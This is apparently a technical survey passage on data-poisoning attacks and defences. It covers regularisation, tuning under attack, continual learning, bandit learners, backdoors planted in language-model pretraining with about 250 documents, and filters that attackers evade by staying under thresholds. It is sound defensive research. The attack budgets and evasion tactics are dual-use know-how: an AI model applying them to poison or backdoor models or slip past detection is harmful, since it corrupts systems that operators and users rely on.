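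d = 1/(1 + C(1 + κ)²)

The regularisation pull has the same effect on d as multiplying C by (1 + κ)². With κ = 1, the effective value of C is four times as large, as if the attacker had lost access to three quarters of each batch.

| κ | Action at C = 1 | Long-run d at C = 1 | Action at C = 0.1 | Long-run d at C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
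| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.43 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.54 | 0.38 |

At C = 1, the attacker perturbs the data less as κ grows. At C = 0.1, he perturbs it more at first, because the damage is still worth the extra effort, and starts to perturb it less only once κ passes 2.16. Weak regularisation can therefore lead an attacker with a low C to make larger perturbations, even though it reduces the damage.

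If the learner rejects labels that overshoot the target, d cannot exceed 1/(1 + κ), however small C is. An attacker who wants to reverse a classifier has to push d past 0.5, so a pull with κ above 1 stops him. If the learner accepts such labels, he succeeds when C is below 1/(1 + κ)².

### A pull towards zero

Ordinary ridge regression and weight decay pull the parameters towards zero, which needs no trusted model. Take the reversed classifier as the target again, and let s be the student's output as a multiple of the teacher's. The labels are then 1 − 2a times the teacher's output, and in the long run

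s = (1 − 2a)/(1 + κ)

The relative distance is d = (1 − s)/2. Minimising the same running cost as before gives

a = (2 + κ) / (2(1 + C(1 + κ)²))

The student's answers flip when s passes through zero, which happens at a = 0.5 for any κ. Setting a to 0.5 in the formula shows that accuracy collapses at C = 1/(1 + κ), compared with C = 1 for the unregularised student. Each unit of action moves the regularised student only 1/(1 + κ) as far, so the attacker needs a lower C before an action of 0.5 is worthwhile.

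| κ | Trusted model: C must be below | Action needed | Zero: C must be below | Action needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The pull towards zero protects less because zero lies halfway between the teacher and the reversed teacher, so it helps the attacker on the first half of his route and resists him only on the second. It also does nothing against an attacker whose action is fixed in advance. If he relabels 60% of a large batch, the student gives wrong answers at every κ.

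### Shorter memory and later attacks

Both penalties change how long the damage from poisoning lasts. After each step, a fraction 1 − η(1 + κ) of the earlier damage remains. With η = 0.1, that fraction is 90% without regularisation (κ = 0) and 80% with κ = 1, so regularisation cuts the time for damage to halve from about seven steps to about three.

An attacker who cares only about the final model already does best to spend late against a forgetful learner, and a shorter memory pushes his spending later still. Suppose he wants to reach d = 0.25 after 20 steps at the lowest squared cost, and the learner is pulled towards a trusted model:

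| | κ = 0 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest squared cost | 1.21 | 2.25 |
| Last action | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Share of budget spent in the last five steps | 66% | 89% |
| Extra cost of a constant attack | 34% | 127% |

With regularisation, an attacker needs more perturbation to do the same damage and loses more by timing it badly. Both effects hurt an attacker who doesn't know when training will end. The operator also gains more from finishing with trusted data, because five clean steps remove 67% of the damage, compared with 41% without regularisation.

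If the attacker's objective counts every model, early perturbations still affect the most models, but each effect fades sooner. In the earlier on-off example, the attacker used full force for 14 of the 20 steps. With κ = 1, however, he can never gain more from a unit of perturbation than the 0.5 penalty on it, so he doesn't perturb the data at all.

### A pull towards the previous model

Some learners receive data in large portions and fit each portion fully, with a penalty for moving away from the model they had before. Engineers use this penalty to stop a model from forgetting what it learned earlier. For the linear learner, minimising ½(d − a)² plus (κ/2)(d − previous d)² gives

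new d = (κ × previous d + a)/(1 + κ)

The regularised update is the unregularised rule with a learning rate of 1/(1 + κ), where κ is the penalty's weight. With κ = 9, one fully poisoned portion moves the model 10% of the way to the target, and 12% of that damage remains after 20 clean portions. With κ = 99, the model moves only 1% of the way, but 82% of the damage remains. The penalty doesn't affect a learner that takes only one gradient step per portion, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the previous model.

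The penalty therefore slows the attack and then preserves its effect. A patient attacker still ends at d = 1/(1 + C), because the penalty pulls towards the current model, not a fixed point. The penalty also makes timing matter less for the final model. If κ rises by one with every portion, the learning rate is 1/t and all portions have equal weight.

### What the operator pays

Regularising towards a trusted model shrinks every departure from that model by the same factor, whether an attacker or a real change in the world caused it. Suppose a spam filter's trusted weight for "refund" is 1, but a large shop starts sending legitimate refund notices and the correct weight falls to 0. With κ = 1, the filter settles at 0.5 and stays there.

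Regularising the student's weights towards zero shrinks its outputs on clean data to 1/(1 + κ) of their correct size. At κ = 1, the squared error is a quarter of the teacher's average squared output. The outputs still have the right signs in this example, but only because all the features have equal variance. In general, ridge regression with uncorrelated features multiplies the weight on a feature with variance v by v/(v + κ). At κ = 1, a rare word with variance 0.01 keeps about 1% of its weight, even if it reliably indicates spam.

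A pull towards the previous model delays learning but causes no lasting bias. At κ = 99, the learner needs about 69 portions to get halfway to a new correct answer.

The best strength depends on the attack. Suppose the correct model has moved a distance b from the trusted one, and the attacker's labels would move an unregularised learner a distance h away from the correct model, at right angles to b. The squared error of the regularised learner is then

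(κb/(1 + κ))² + (h/(1 + κ))²

which is smallest at κ = (h/b)². Without an attack the best κ is zero. If h grows in proportion to the poisoned fraction, doubling the fraction quadruples the best κ. No single value suits both a clean dataset and a heavily poisoned one.

### Choosing the strength under attack

Operators usually tune the regularisation strength, κ, to the data, but most studies of optimal poisoning fixed it before the attack began. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) argued that fixing κ leads studies to misjudge the attack, because an attacker may optimise the poisoning points against a κ tuned on clean data while a careful operator would retune it on the poisoned data. They first proposed this analysis in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020).

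Their formulation adds a third party to the two nested optimisations of an attack on a fixed dataset. While the attacker chooses the poisoning points, the operator chooses κ to minimise the loss on a small trusted validation set. In the worst case the attacker knows the validation set and simply tries to maximise the same loss:

minimise over κ, maximise over poisoning points: validation loss of the trained model

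Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call the general version multiobjective bilevel optimisation. To solve it, they differentiate through the training steps, as in back-gradient attacks, then move the poisoning points up the gradient of the validation loss and κ down it, and repeat. This finds a local solution at best. In the formula, the operator chooses κ first, but a real operator tunes κ on data that already contains the poison. The two orders are guaranteed to give the same answer only if the problem has a saddle point, which a non-convex problem may not have.

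The trusted set is essential for tuning the regularisation because cross-validation draws its validation data from the training data. If the training data is poisoned, both parts of the split contain poison, and tuning favours settings that fit it.

In a small example with 32 training points in two classes, a single poisoning point greatly shifted the decision boundary of an unregularised logistic regression classifier. With regularisation (κ = 20), the boundary hardly moved. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tried the poisoning point in different places and tuned κ each time. The best κ was largest where the point would have done the most damage to an unregularised classifier.

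The main experiments used three pairs of image classes:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Trusted images | Large fixed κ for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits 0 and 8 | 5,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trousers and pullovers | 5,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Aeroplanes and frogs | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training images (35%) in steps of 350, giving each replacement a false label and then optimising its pixels. On CIFAR-10, each step meant adjusting more than a million pixel values at once.

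The attack badly damaged logistic regression both without regularisation and with κ chosen by cross-validation on clean data. A large fixed κ kept the error fairly stable under attack but gave a worse classifier when there was no attack, most clearly on CIFAR-10. When κ was tuned on trusted data, the error without an attack was about as low as the unregularised classifier's, and the error under heavy poisoning was close to that with the large fixed κ.

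The tuned κ rose with the poisoned fraction and then levelled off. The simple calculation above predicts the rise but not the levelling-off, since (h/b)² has no upper limit. The mechanism is probably different too. In these experiments, poisoning inflated the parameters of the unregularised classifier, and regularisation directly opposes this by pulling them towards zero. Labels chosen to produce the reversed classifier shrink the parameters first, so regularisation would help less against them.

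An earlier attack on feature selection, by Xiao and colleagues in 2015, kept κ constant and found regularised linear classifiers very vulnerable. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call this conclusion too pessimistic. Their own results are more favourable partly because they give the operator several hundred extra images that the attacker can read but can't alter.

A larger trusted validation set did not always help the learner, because the attacker uses it too. Against unregularised classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger validation set made the attack more effective, since the poisoning points no longer overfitted a small sample. With a tuned κ, a smaller validation set gave lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but higher test error on CIFAR-10. An attacker who couldn't see the validation set would presumably lose this advantage, but the experiments didn't test such an attacker.

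The same comparison on neural networks with two hidden layers gave similar results, but regularisation made a bigger difference than in logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute this to the networks' flexibility, which gives an attacker more ways to change the decision boundary. They also let each layer have its own κ. The values for the later layers rose faster as poisoning increased, which suggests that the attack affects those layers more, though the difference narrowed under very strong attacks. They recommend separate κ values as potentially useful, but the test errors with one κ and with three were very similar.

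A penalty on the sum of the parameters' absolute values protected against poisoning about as well as the usual squared penalty. This is somewhat surprising, because only the squared penalty is known to make learners stable against small changes in the data. The trusted data may therefore matter more than the form of the penalty.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, had reported the same pattern for logistic regression, including on ImageNet pictures of dogs and fish. They advised organisations that train on untrusted data to readjust their hyperparameters regularly. All these attacks were meant to degrade the model's overall performance. A backdoor or targeted attack may barely change the validation loss, and an operator tuning on that loss would then have no reason to raise κ.

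### Poisoning a sequence of tasks

In continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of datasets and usually can't return to earlier ones. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies learners whose regularisation pulls them towards the previous model as they fit each new task. A matrix Hₜ sets the strength of this pull, which can differ between directions in parameter space and change from task to task.

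Out of T tasks, an attacker poisons K. He knows the current model and dataset, and the expected squared size of his perturbation may be at most M per poisoned task. Hu and Duan treat the contest as a zero-sum game over the excess risk, which is the model's expected loss on the tasks so far minus that of the best possible single model. They classify attacks by how these quantities grow with T:

- An attack is frequent if K grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if K stays below a fixed number.
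- It is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if M grows more slowly.
- It is shifted if the perturbation has a non-zero average given what the attacker knows, and non-shifted if it is pure noise around zero.

| Attack | Result for learners with this kind of pull |
|---|---|
| Frequent, bounded, shifted | No guarantee that the excess risk goes to zero |
| Frequent, unbounded, shifted or not | No guarantee |
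| Infrequent, unbounded, shifted or not | Goes to zero if the learner checks for attacks |
| Frequent, bounded, non-shifted | Goes to zero, and faster with a suitable Hₜ |

The proof of the first impossibility uses the simplest possible stream. Each task is a single number, the correct value plus noise, and the attacker adds a constant Δ to all of them. After each task the learner keeps a share cₜ of its old estimate, where cₜ = Hₜ/(1 + Hₜ). If its initial error was e₀, its average error after T tasks is

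Δ + c₁c₂…c_T × (e₀ − Δ)

If the product of the shares shrinks to zero, the effect of the learner's starting point disappears, and the attack leaves the learner with an error of Δ. If the product stays above zero, part of the initial error remains permanently, even without an attack. Every sequence of regularisation strengths leads to one of these two outcomes.

The final estimate is a weighted average of the tasks. If the attacker's noise has mean zero, the noise in this estimate is smallest when all T tasks have equal weight. Even then, the attacker's noise contributes a variance of M/T, which doesn't shrink as T increases if M grows in proportion to T.

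The theorem covers only learners that update by this rule, and it establishes only that such problem instances exist. In the proof's example, a stream with Δ added to every task is identical to a clean stream with a different correct value, so no other learner could do better without outside information. But the definition of "frequent" also includes an attacker who reaches only a tenth of the tasks, and in that case the choice of learner matters a great deal. A plain average of all tasks would be off by Δ/10, which grows without limit as Δ grows. A learner that stored every number and took the median would be off by at most about 0.14 standard deviations of the noise, if the noise is normally distributed. (This illustration is not in the paper.) The theorem does not cover the median learner because that learner has to keep its past data.

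### Rejecting a task as an infinite pull

If Hₜ is infinite, the new task doesn't change the model. Hu and Duan use this to treat detection as a form of regularisation, since rejecting a suspicious task is equivalent to making Hₜ infinite for that task.

A large change in the model is an ambiguous warning sign, because it can come from an attack or from an honest task that corrects the damage from an earlier attack. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification combines the last two updates so that the model's earlier state cancels out.

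In the single-number example, their formula for the score reduces to

|update at t / (1 − cₜ) − cₜ₋₁ × update at t − 1 / (1 − cₜ₋₁)|

and this equals the plain difference between the two tasks' numbers. Suppose the correct value is 1, past attacks have left the estimate at 3, and both shares are 0.9. Two honest tasks move the estimate by −0.2 and then −0.18. Both changes look suspicious, but the score is |−1.8 + 1.8| = 0. If the second task's number had been 6, the score would have been 5.

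The learner flags a pair of tasks when their score is well above the average of recent scores. It can't identify which of the two is poisoned, so it discards both and returns to the model it had before those tasks.

For linear regression with poisoned labels, Hu and Duan use a threshold calculated from the noise instead of a comparison with recent scores. They prove that the final excess risk is at most of order K²/(εT), where ε is the accepted probability of a false alarm anywhere in the stream. The threshold grows like √(T/ε), so the attacker can make larger shifts undetected when the stream is longer. K undetected shifts of that size, averaged over T tasks, move the model by about K/√(εT), and squaring this gives the bound. With K fixed, the excess risk goes to zero as T grows. If K doubles, the operator needs four times as many tasks for the same guarantee.

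The threshold is very permissive because the proof allows for any noise distribution with a known variance. In the single-number example with 100 tasks and ε = 0.05, it is about 63 standard deviations of the noise. For noise without heavy tails, Hu and Duan derive a much tighter threshold that depends on the logarithm of T.

They tested the detector with the simpler rule, flagging any score more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five. They split each of two image datasets into 100 tasks of 500 images and poisoned ten of the tasks. For CIFAR-100, they trained only a final linear layer on top of a large pretrained network, and for CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network from scratch. The detector caught every attack on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked learner. Two standard methods without detection, elastic weight consolidation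 (EWC) and iCaRL, learned more slowly under attack. EWC penalises changes to parameters, most heavily for those that mattered most in earlier tasks. iCaRL stores a few old examples of each class and trains on them again, and it did better than EWC because its stored examples were clean.

These attacks were easy to detect. On CIFAR-100 the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 features of every image in a poisoned task, a total squared perturbation of 38.4 million. An attacker who knew the detection rule would try to stay just below its threshold, and the experiment doesn't show how much damage that attack could do. The tasks were also random portions of one dataset, so neighbouring tasks always looked alike unless one was poisoned. When a real change makes two neighbouring tasks differ, the score rises just as it does under attack, and the detector may discard the data the learner needs to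 adapt.

### Noise in the most sensitive direction

If an attacker adds noise to every task, the learner can't defend itself by rejecting noisy tasks, because it would have nothing left to learn from. If the noise is bounded and centred on zero, the learner doesn't need to reject anything, because the noise averages out over time. The attacker can then only slow the learning down, and Hu and Duan work out the best way to do this and how the choice of Hₜ limits the attacker.

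The attacker's best strategy against a fixed Hₜ is to put all the noise into the direction that moves the model most. When regularisation is weak, this is the direction in which the data carries the least information, because a small change in the labels there shifts the fitted parameters a lot.

The defence strengthens regularisation in the most sensitive directions, which Hu and Duan call the protected set, until they are all equally sensitive. In other directions, the learner uses the strength that would be best without an attack. Stronger regularisation slows learning in the protected directions, where the data was already least informative, so the operator has to balance that delay against the attacker's noise. Hu and Duan find the exact balance for linear regression when all tasks share the same principal directions.

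For the special case where the protected set stays the same over time, Hu and Duan compare the new defence's bound with that of an EWC-style pull, which is optimal without an attack. The attack's contribution to the bound depends on the single worst direction under the EWC-style pull, and on an average over the protected set under the new defence. For a fixed M, both bounds fall in proportion to 1/T, so the claimed "fast convergence" is an improvement by a constant factor. That factor can be large if the data is much less informative in some directions than in others.

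On CIFAR-100, with every task under attack and M = 2,000, the defence learned faster and lost less accuracy than EWC. It also beat EWC in a synthetic regression with eight parameters and ten tasks, averaged over 500 simulated attacks. iCaRL had beaten EWC when attacks were rare, but now did much worse than EWC. Hu and Duan attribute this to iCaRL's lack of a penalty on movement, which makes it react more strongly to noise in its most sensitive features.

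## How the required budget grows with the length of training

Longer training gives the learner more clean data, but whether the attacker needs a larger budget depends on the learner and the attacker's aim. The required budget may stay constant, grow with the logarithm of the training length, or grow in proportion to it. The figures below for the linear learner and the spam filter are worked examples, not published results.

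### A fixed number or a fixed fraction

Because the linear learner with η = 0.1 forgets quickly, an attacker who only wants to shift the final model spends most of his budget in the last few steps, and it hardly matters to him how many steps came before. To bring the model to a relative distance d at the end of T steps, he needs a total squared cost of at least

19d² / (1 − 0.81ᵀ)

For d = 0.5, this is 5.41 with 10 steps, 4.82 with 20, and 4.75 with 100 or more. To hold the model at 0.5 throughout training, the attacker needs an action of 0.5 at every step, which adds 0.25 to the required budget each time.

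The same contrast appears when the attacker counts poisoned steps. Seven fully poisoned steps at the end push the model past 0.5, whether training lasts 20 steps or a million. They make up 35% of the short stream and 0.0007% of the long one. But to hold the model at 0.5, the attacker has to poison half of the data. Hu and Duan make the same distinction when they divide attacks on continual learning into infrequent and frequent ones.

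A fixed number of poisoned steps is enough for training of any length only if the attacker can poison the last steps and the learner gives older data less weight. Seven poisoned steps placed at random in a stream of 1,000 shift such a learner's final model by only 0.007 on average. If the learner weights all data equally, they shift the model by 0.007 wherever they fall.

| Learning rate and aim | Squared cost, 100 steps | Squared cost, 1,000 steps |
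|---|---|---|
| Constant, final model at 0.5 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Constant, model held at 0.5 throughout | 25 | 250 |
| 1/t, final model at 0.5 | 25 | 250 |

The second row leaves out the small extra cost of getting from 0 to 0.5.

### Why a bandit learner costs so little to steer

An attacker can control nearly every decision of a bandit learner with a total perturbation that grows only as log T, where T is the number of rounds. In its simplest form, such a learner repeatedly picks one of K options, receives a reward for that option only, and tries to earn as much as possible. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who sees each choice and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to pick a suboptimal target option in all but a vanishing share of the rounds. The total perturbation is the sum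 of the absolute changes to the rewards.

The attacker leaves the target option's rewards unchanged and lowers the rewards of the other options until they look worse. The learner, working as designed, then settles on the target and tries the others less and less often. An ε-greedy learner, for example, picks an option at random with a small probability that shrinks over time, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average reward so far. With two options and a probability of 1/t at round t, it tries the non-target option about five times in the first 10,000 rounds and nine or ten times in the first 100 million. The attacker has to alter rewards only in those rounds, so training for 10,000 times as long roughly doubles the required budget.

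The attacker can never stop poisoning the linear learner's data, because the learner keeps receiving clean data that undoes the attack's effect. A misled bandit learner, however, rarely collects the data that would correct it.

This works only if the attacker lowers the rewards of the other options. As Jun and colleagues point out, an attacker who instead raises the target's rewards has to do so every time the learner picks the target. If the attack succeeds, the learner picks the target in nearly every round, so the required budget grows in proportion to T.

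In one simulation, an ε-greedy learner picked the worse of two options 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds under attack, and six times without an attack. Another attack targeted UCB, a learner that adds an exploration bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is 3σ√(log t / N), where σ measures the noise in the rewards, t is the round number, and N is the number of times the learner has tried the option. UCB picked the attacker's target in all but two of 10 million rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without one. The attacker changed the rewards a lot near the beginning and very little afterwards, because the first changes lowered the other option's average reward so much that the learner avoided it for a long time.

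The attacker estimates the options' average rewards from the rewards he sees, so he doesn't need to know the true averages. He adds a safety margin that shrinks as his estimates improve. A cruder attacker could subtract the same amount every time, but he succeeds only if that amount exceeds the largest gap between the target and any better option, and he doesn't know that gap.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) showed that the attacker doesn't need to know the learning algorithm. Its attack works with a budget of order log T against any learner whose regret grows no faster than log T. In simulations it needed a slightly larger budget than Jun and colleagues' tailored attack on ε-greedy and a much larger one than their attack on UCB. *Adversarial bandits*, learners built for rewards that can change arbitrarily from round to round, are also vulnerable. According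 to *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023), an attacker can make any such learner with vanishing average regret pick the target almost always, using a total budget that grows more slowly than T. The paper also proves a matching lower bound for attackers who don't know the learner.

### The least the attacker can spend

Jun and colleagues left open whether a cheaper attack exists. For UCB the answer follows from the exploration bonus. Suppose the learner tries a non-target option N times in T rounds, and that this option's true average is higher than the target's by Δ. By the end its bonus is 3σ√(log T / N), and the attacker must have lowered its average by about that much plus Δ. Over N rounds this adds up to

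NΔ + 3σ√(N log T)

which is smallest when N is 1. The attacker should therefore make one huge change and scare the learner off for good, at a cost that grows only with √log T.

Jun and colleagues had already found this rate for an attacker who knows T in advance. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, achieved it without that knowledge by increasing the safety margin by 10% each time the learner returns to a non-target option. The learner tries each of these options only about log log T times. Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can improve on this rate by more than log log factors. Against ε-greedy, the required budget must grow at least as fast as Δ log T, because this learner picks options at random on a fixed schedule that low rewards don't change.

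The one huge change is often impossible, because clicks and star ratings have a limited range. With σ = 0.5 and 10 million rounds, the attacker would have to lower a reward by about 6. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Its attacker replaces every non-target reward with 0, which requires an expected perturbation budget of order log T.

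They also proved that UCB can't be steered with a smaller budget when rewards have this range. Once t is large enough, UCB tries every option at least log(t/2) times in t rounds, whatever rewards it receives. With two options, this holds from about 13,000 rounds. If the attacker's total change is of a lower order than log T, UCB still finds the best option through those repeated tries, and its regret grows more slowly than T. The required budget against UCB is therefore of order √log T if rewards are unlimited and log T if they are not, so the two lower bounds don't contradict each other.

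For a learner such as UCB, Rangi and colleagues' bound is proportional to log T divided by the square of the target's average reward. The bound is therefore large when the target earns almost nothing, because replacing the other rewards with 0 then barely makes the target look better.

### Fake records before the learner starts

All these attackers can intervene for as long as the learner runs, but someone who buys fake reviews may have access only to the records a new recommendation system starts from. Liu and Shroff considered an attacker who alters a log of past rewards before an update. The attacker's only goal was to make the learner choose a target option next. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 simulations on each of three learners, with five options and 1,000 recorded rounds. The changes amounted to less than 10% of the overall size of the rewards for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for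 Thompson sampling, which picks options according to their probability of being best.

In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) asked how many fake records an attacker needs to control every choice a learner makes until round T. The attacker must add the records before the learner starts running, and their rewards must be valid. The records can be good ratings for the target, bad ratings for its competitors, or both.

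Good ratings wear off. The learner picks the target in every round, so genuine rewards pile up and dilute the fake ones, just as they do for a learner with a rate of 1/t. Suppose the target's genuine rewards are close to the minimum and the attacker wants its average to be still ρ above the minimum at the end. With rewards between 0 and 1, he needs about ρT top ratings. Bad ratings for a competitor keep their effect because the learner never tries that option again, but its exploration bonus rises slowly with log t. To keep the bonus below ρ, he needs about 9σ² log T / ρ² bad ratings for each of the K − 1 competitors. The total is

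ρT + 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ²

A larger ρ makes the first term larger and the second smaller. At the best value of ρ, the attacker uses two thirds of his fake records to promote the target, and the total grows as T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3).

If the target's genuine rewards are well above the minimum, he doesn't have to promote it. He only has to suppress its competitors, and his cost is of order K log T. The difference is enormous. With two options and σ = 0.5, the formulas give these approximate numbers of fake records:

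| Rounds | Target's average near the minimum | Target's average 0.5 above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 59,000 | 124 |
| 1 billion | 6.8 million | 187 |

Even in the case that requires the larger budget, the poisoned fraction falls from 6% to 0.7%. Zeng and colleagues proved lower bounds of the same order in both cases, and the constants also match when the target is close enough to the minimum. In that situation, any attack with a near-minimal budget must use a substantial share of it on promotion. The results assume that the log contains only a few genuine records per option, so an established system with a long history would be harder to mislead.

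### Backdoors in language models

A developer usually shuffles a language model's pretraining text, so an attacker who plants documents on the web can't choose where they appear in the training order. Souly and colleagues found that larger training sets didn't protect the model from planted documents. The linear learner's results imply that they should, because when the attacker can't control the order, the poisoned fraction should determine the outcome.

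They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

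The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, and the successful attacks raised it by more than 200. The backdoor also emerged after a similar number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes, and the agreement was closest in the runs with 500 documents.

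Most of the range in data size comes with a change in model size. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could hide a diluting effect of the extra clean text. The runs on half and twice the usual amount of text separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range. Souly and colleagues covered a wider range by fine-tuning a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the backdoor worked. The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5-turbo.

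An attack needs more poisoned examples when many of them are packed into the same batch. In tests on a partly trained model, the number required at a given density of poison within a batch was the same whether every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch contained poison. Souly and colleagues expect the effect of packing to matter little in practice, because a real attacker would rarely get many documents into one batch.

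These results also suggest that the models forget poisoned documents more slowly than the linear learner does. In the pretraining runs with 250 poisoned documents, those documents were on average about 48 million tokens apart for the smallest model on its usual amount of text, and about a billion apart for the largest. If the models forgot as fast as the linear learner, each document's effect would have vanished long before the next one arrived. The separate tests of early, middle and late poisoning also support this, since the model learned the backdoor about equally well at each stage.

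Further clean pretraining weakens a backdoor only slowly, but later stages of training may do more to remove it. In Souly and colleagues' tests, backdoors from pretraining did not survive the subsequent training that turns a model into an assistant. They cite earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived this training but most backdoors for harmful requests did not. Nobody has shown that the 250 documents that can backdoor a pretrained model are also enough to backdoor a finished product.

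### Why clean data may not dilute a trigger

The spam filter example may explain why the number is nearly constant. Suppose the filter has a separate weight for an odd word that never occurs in genuine mail. Genuine messages don't change this weight, because the word's count in them is zero, which makes the gradient zero. Each poisoned message containing only that word moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance towards the attacker's label. Seven such messages move it more than halfway, whether a thousand or a billion genuine messages arrive in between.

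If the attacker targets the word "refund" instead, every genuine message that contains it pulls the weight back. When messages are mixed randomly, the weight depends on the fraction of "refund" messages he controls. The linear learner with its single number d describes this second case, where poisoned and clean data update the same parameters.

A language model doesn't set aside parameters for a trigger phrase, so the separation is incomplete. That may be why clean training erodes a backdoor at all. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation.

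### Damage to general quality

Halder and colleagues studied an attack where clean and poisoned data do compete. Their power law gives the rise in a language model's perplexity on clean text, relative to a clean model of the same size and training length:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned fraction, and C and the exponent a are fitted constants. (This C is unrelated to the attacker's weight on perturbation cost.) If both stayed the same throughout training, an attacker who wanted a certain loss of quality would need a fixed fraction of the data, and his number of poisoned tokens would have to grow in proportion to the length of training.

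Both constants, C and a, drifted as a model with 774 million parameters trained, so an attacker can't reliably calculate the budget for a long run from measurements on a short one. Both were also higher in larger models, so whether a larger model is more sensitive depends on ε. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has C = 10 and a = 1 and a large one has C = 20 and a = 1.2. The large model is damaged more than the small one if ε is above about 3%, and less if ε is below that.

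The exponent is surprising because the square law for smooth models predicts a = 2. If a fraction ε of the "refund" messages in the spam filter carry a false label, the weight settles at 1 − 2ε instead of 1, and the loss on clean messages rises by ½(2ε)², or 2ε². In Halder and colleagues' general proof, the parameters shift for small ε by

−εH⁻¹g

where H is the Hessian of the clean loss and g is the difference between the gradients on poisoned and clean data. This is the same inverse Hessian that appears in attacks on a fixed dataset. The loss rises with the square of this shift, and if it depends smoothly on ε, only whole-number powers can appear. Stopping training before the minimum adds a term proportional to ε, but that is still a whole-number power.

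To get a fractional exponent, Halder and colleagues combine rare, extreme data with a cut-off that depends on the poisoned fraction. Imagine a learner that estimates an average and clips every value at a limit τ. A high limit preserves more of the information in rare large values, but it also lets each poisoned item pull harder. Let the error from clipping shrink as τ^(−β) and the error from poison grow as ετ^γ. The two are in balance when τ is ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the estimate is then off by an amount proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). Squaring this gives the rise in loss:

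a = 2β/(β + γ)

For example, a is 4/3 when β = 2 and γ = 1. A fixed clipping limit would not produce this result, because the limit has to rise as the poison becomes rarer.

They then solved a regression model exactly and found that the exponent also depends on how much data the learner has for each parameter. Let the probability of a value above t fall as t^(−q). If data is so plentiful that the number of parameters is negligible, the exponent is 2 − 2/q. If the ratio of parameters to data stays fixed while ε shrinks, it is q/(q + 2). For q = 3, these are the consequences of cutting the poisoned fraction to a hundredth:

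| Case | Exponent | Damage falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth model | 2 | 10,000 |
| Plentiful data | 1.33 | 464 |
| Fixed ratio of parameters to data | 0.6 | 16 |

An operator who removes 99% of the poison therefore gains far less in the last case than the smooth model predicts. Simulations of the regression model agreed with both fractional exponents, but Halder and colleagues present the link to language models as a hypothesis. In language models, limited training time would act as the cut-off for the directions in which the loss barely curves. They found numerical evidence that such directions have the necessary heavy-tailed distribution.

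Souly and colleagues' near-constant number and Halder and colleagues' power law could both hold for the same model. Souly and colleagues measured what a model does after a trigger, while Halder and colleagues measured how well it predicts ordinary text. Halder and colleagues also used larger poisoned fractions because they wanted to see general damage. A backdoor can work without such damage. When Souly and colleagues tested a backdoored 6.9-billion-parameter model on eight standard benchmarks, every score was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

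## Detection and certified defences

Operators can inspect data and discard suspicious items before training. An attacker who knows the inspection rule will keep his changes just within it, so the rule works like a budget. The calculations for the linear learner and the coin example below are illustrations, not published results.

### A filter as a limit per step

Suppose a filter compares each label with a trusted estimate and rejects any label that has moved more than 60% of the way to the attacker's target. This caps every action at 0.6. Without the cap, an attacker who wants the linear learner with η = 0.1 to end at d = 0.5 after 20 steps would raise his actions from 0.13 to 0.96. With the cap, he compensates by starting at 0.27 and holds the last twelve actions at 0.6.

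| Cap on each action | Steps at the cap | Lowest squared cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.82 |
| 0.8 | Last 3 | 4.87 |
| 0.6 | Last 12 | 5.73 |
| 0.57 | Last 19 | 6.44 |
| 0.56 | – | Goal out of reach |

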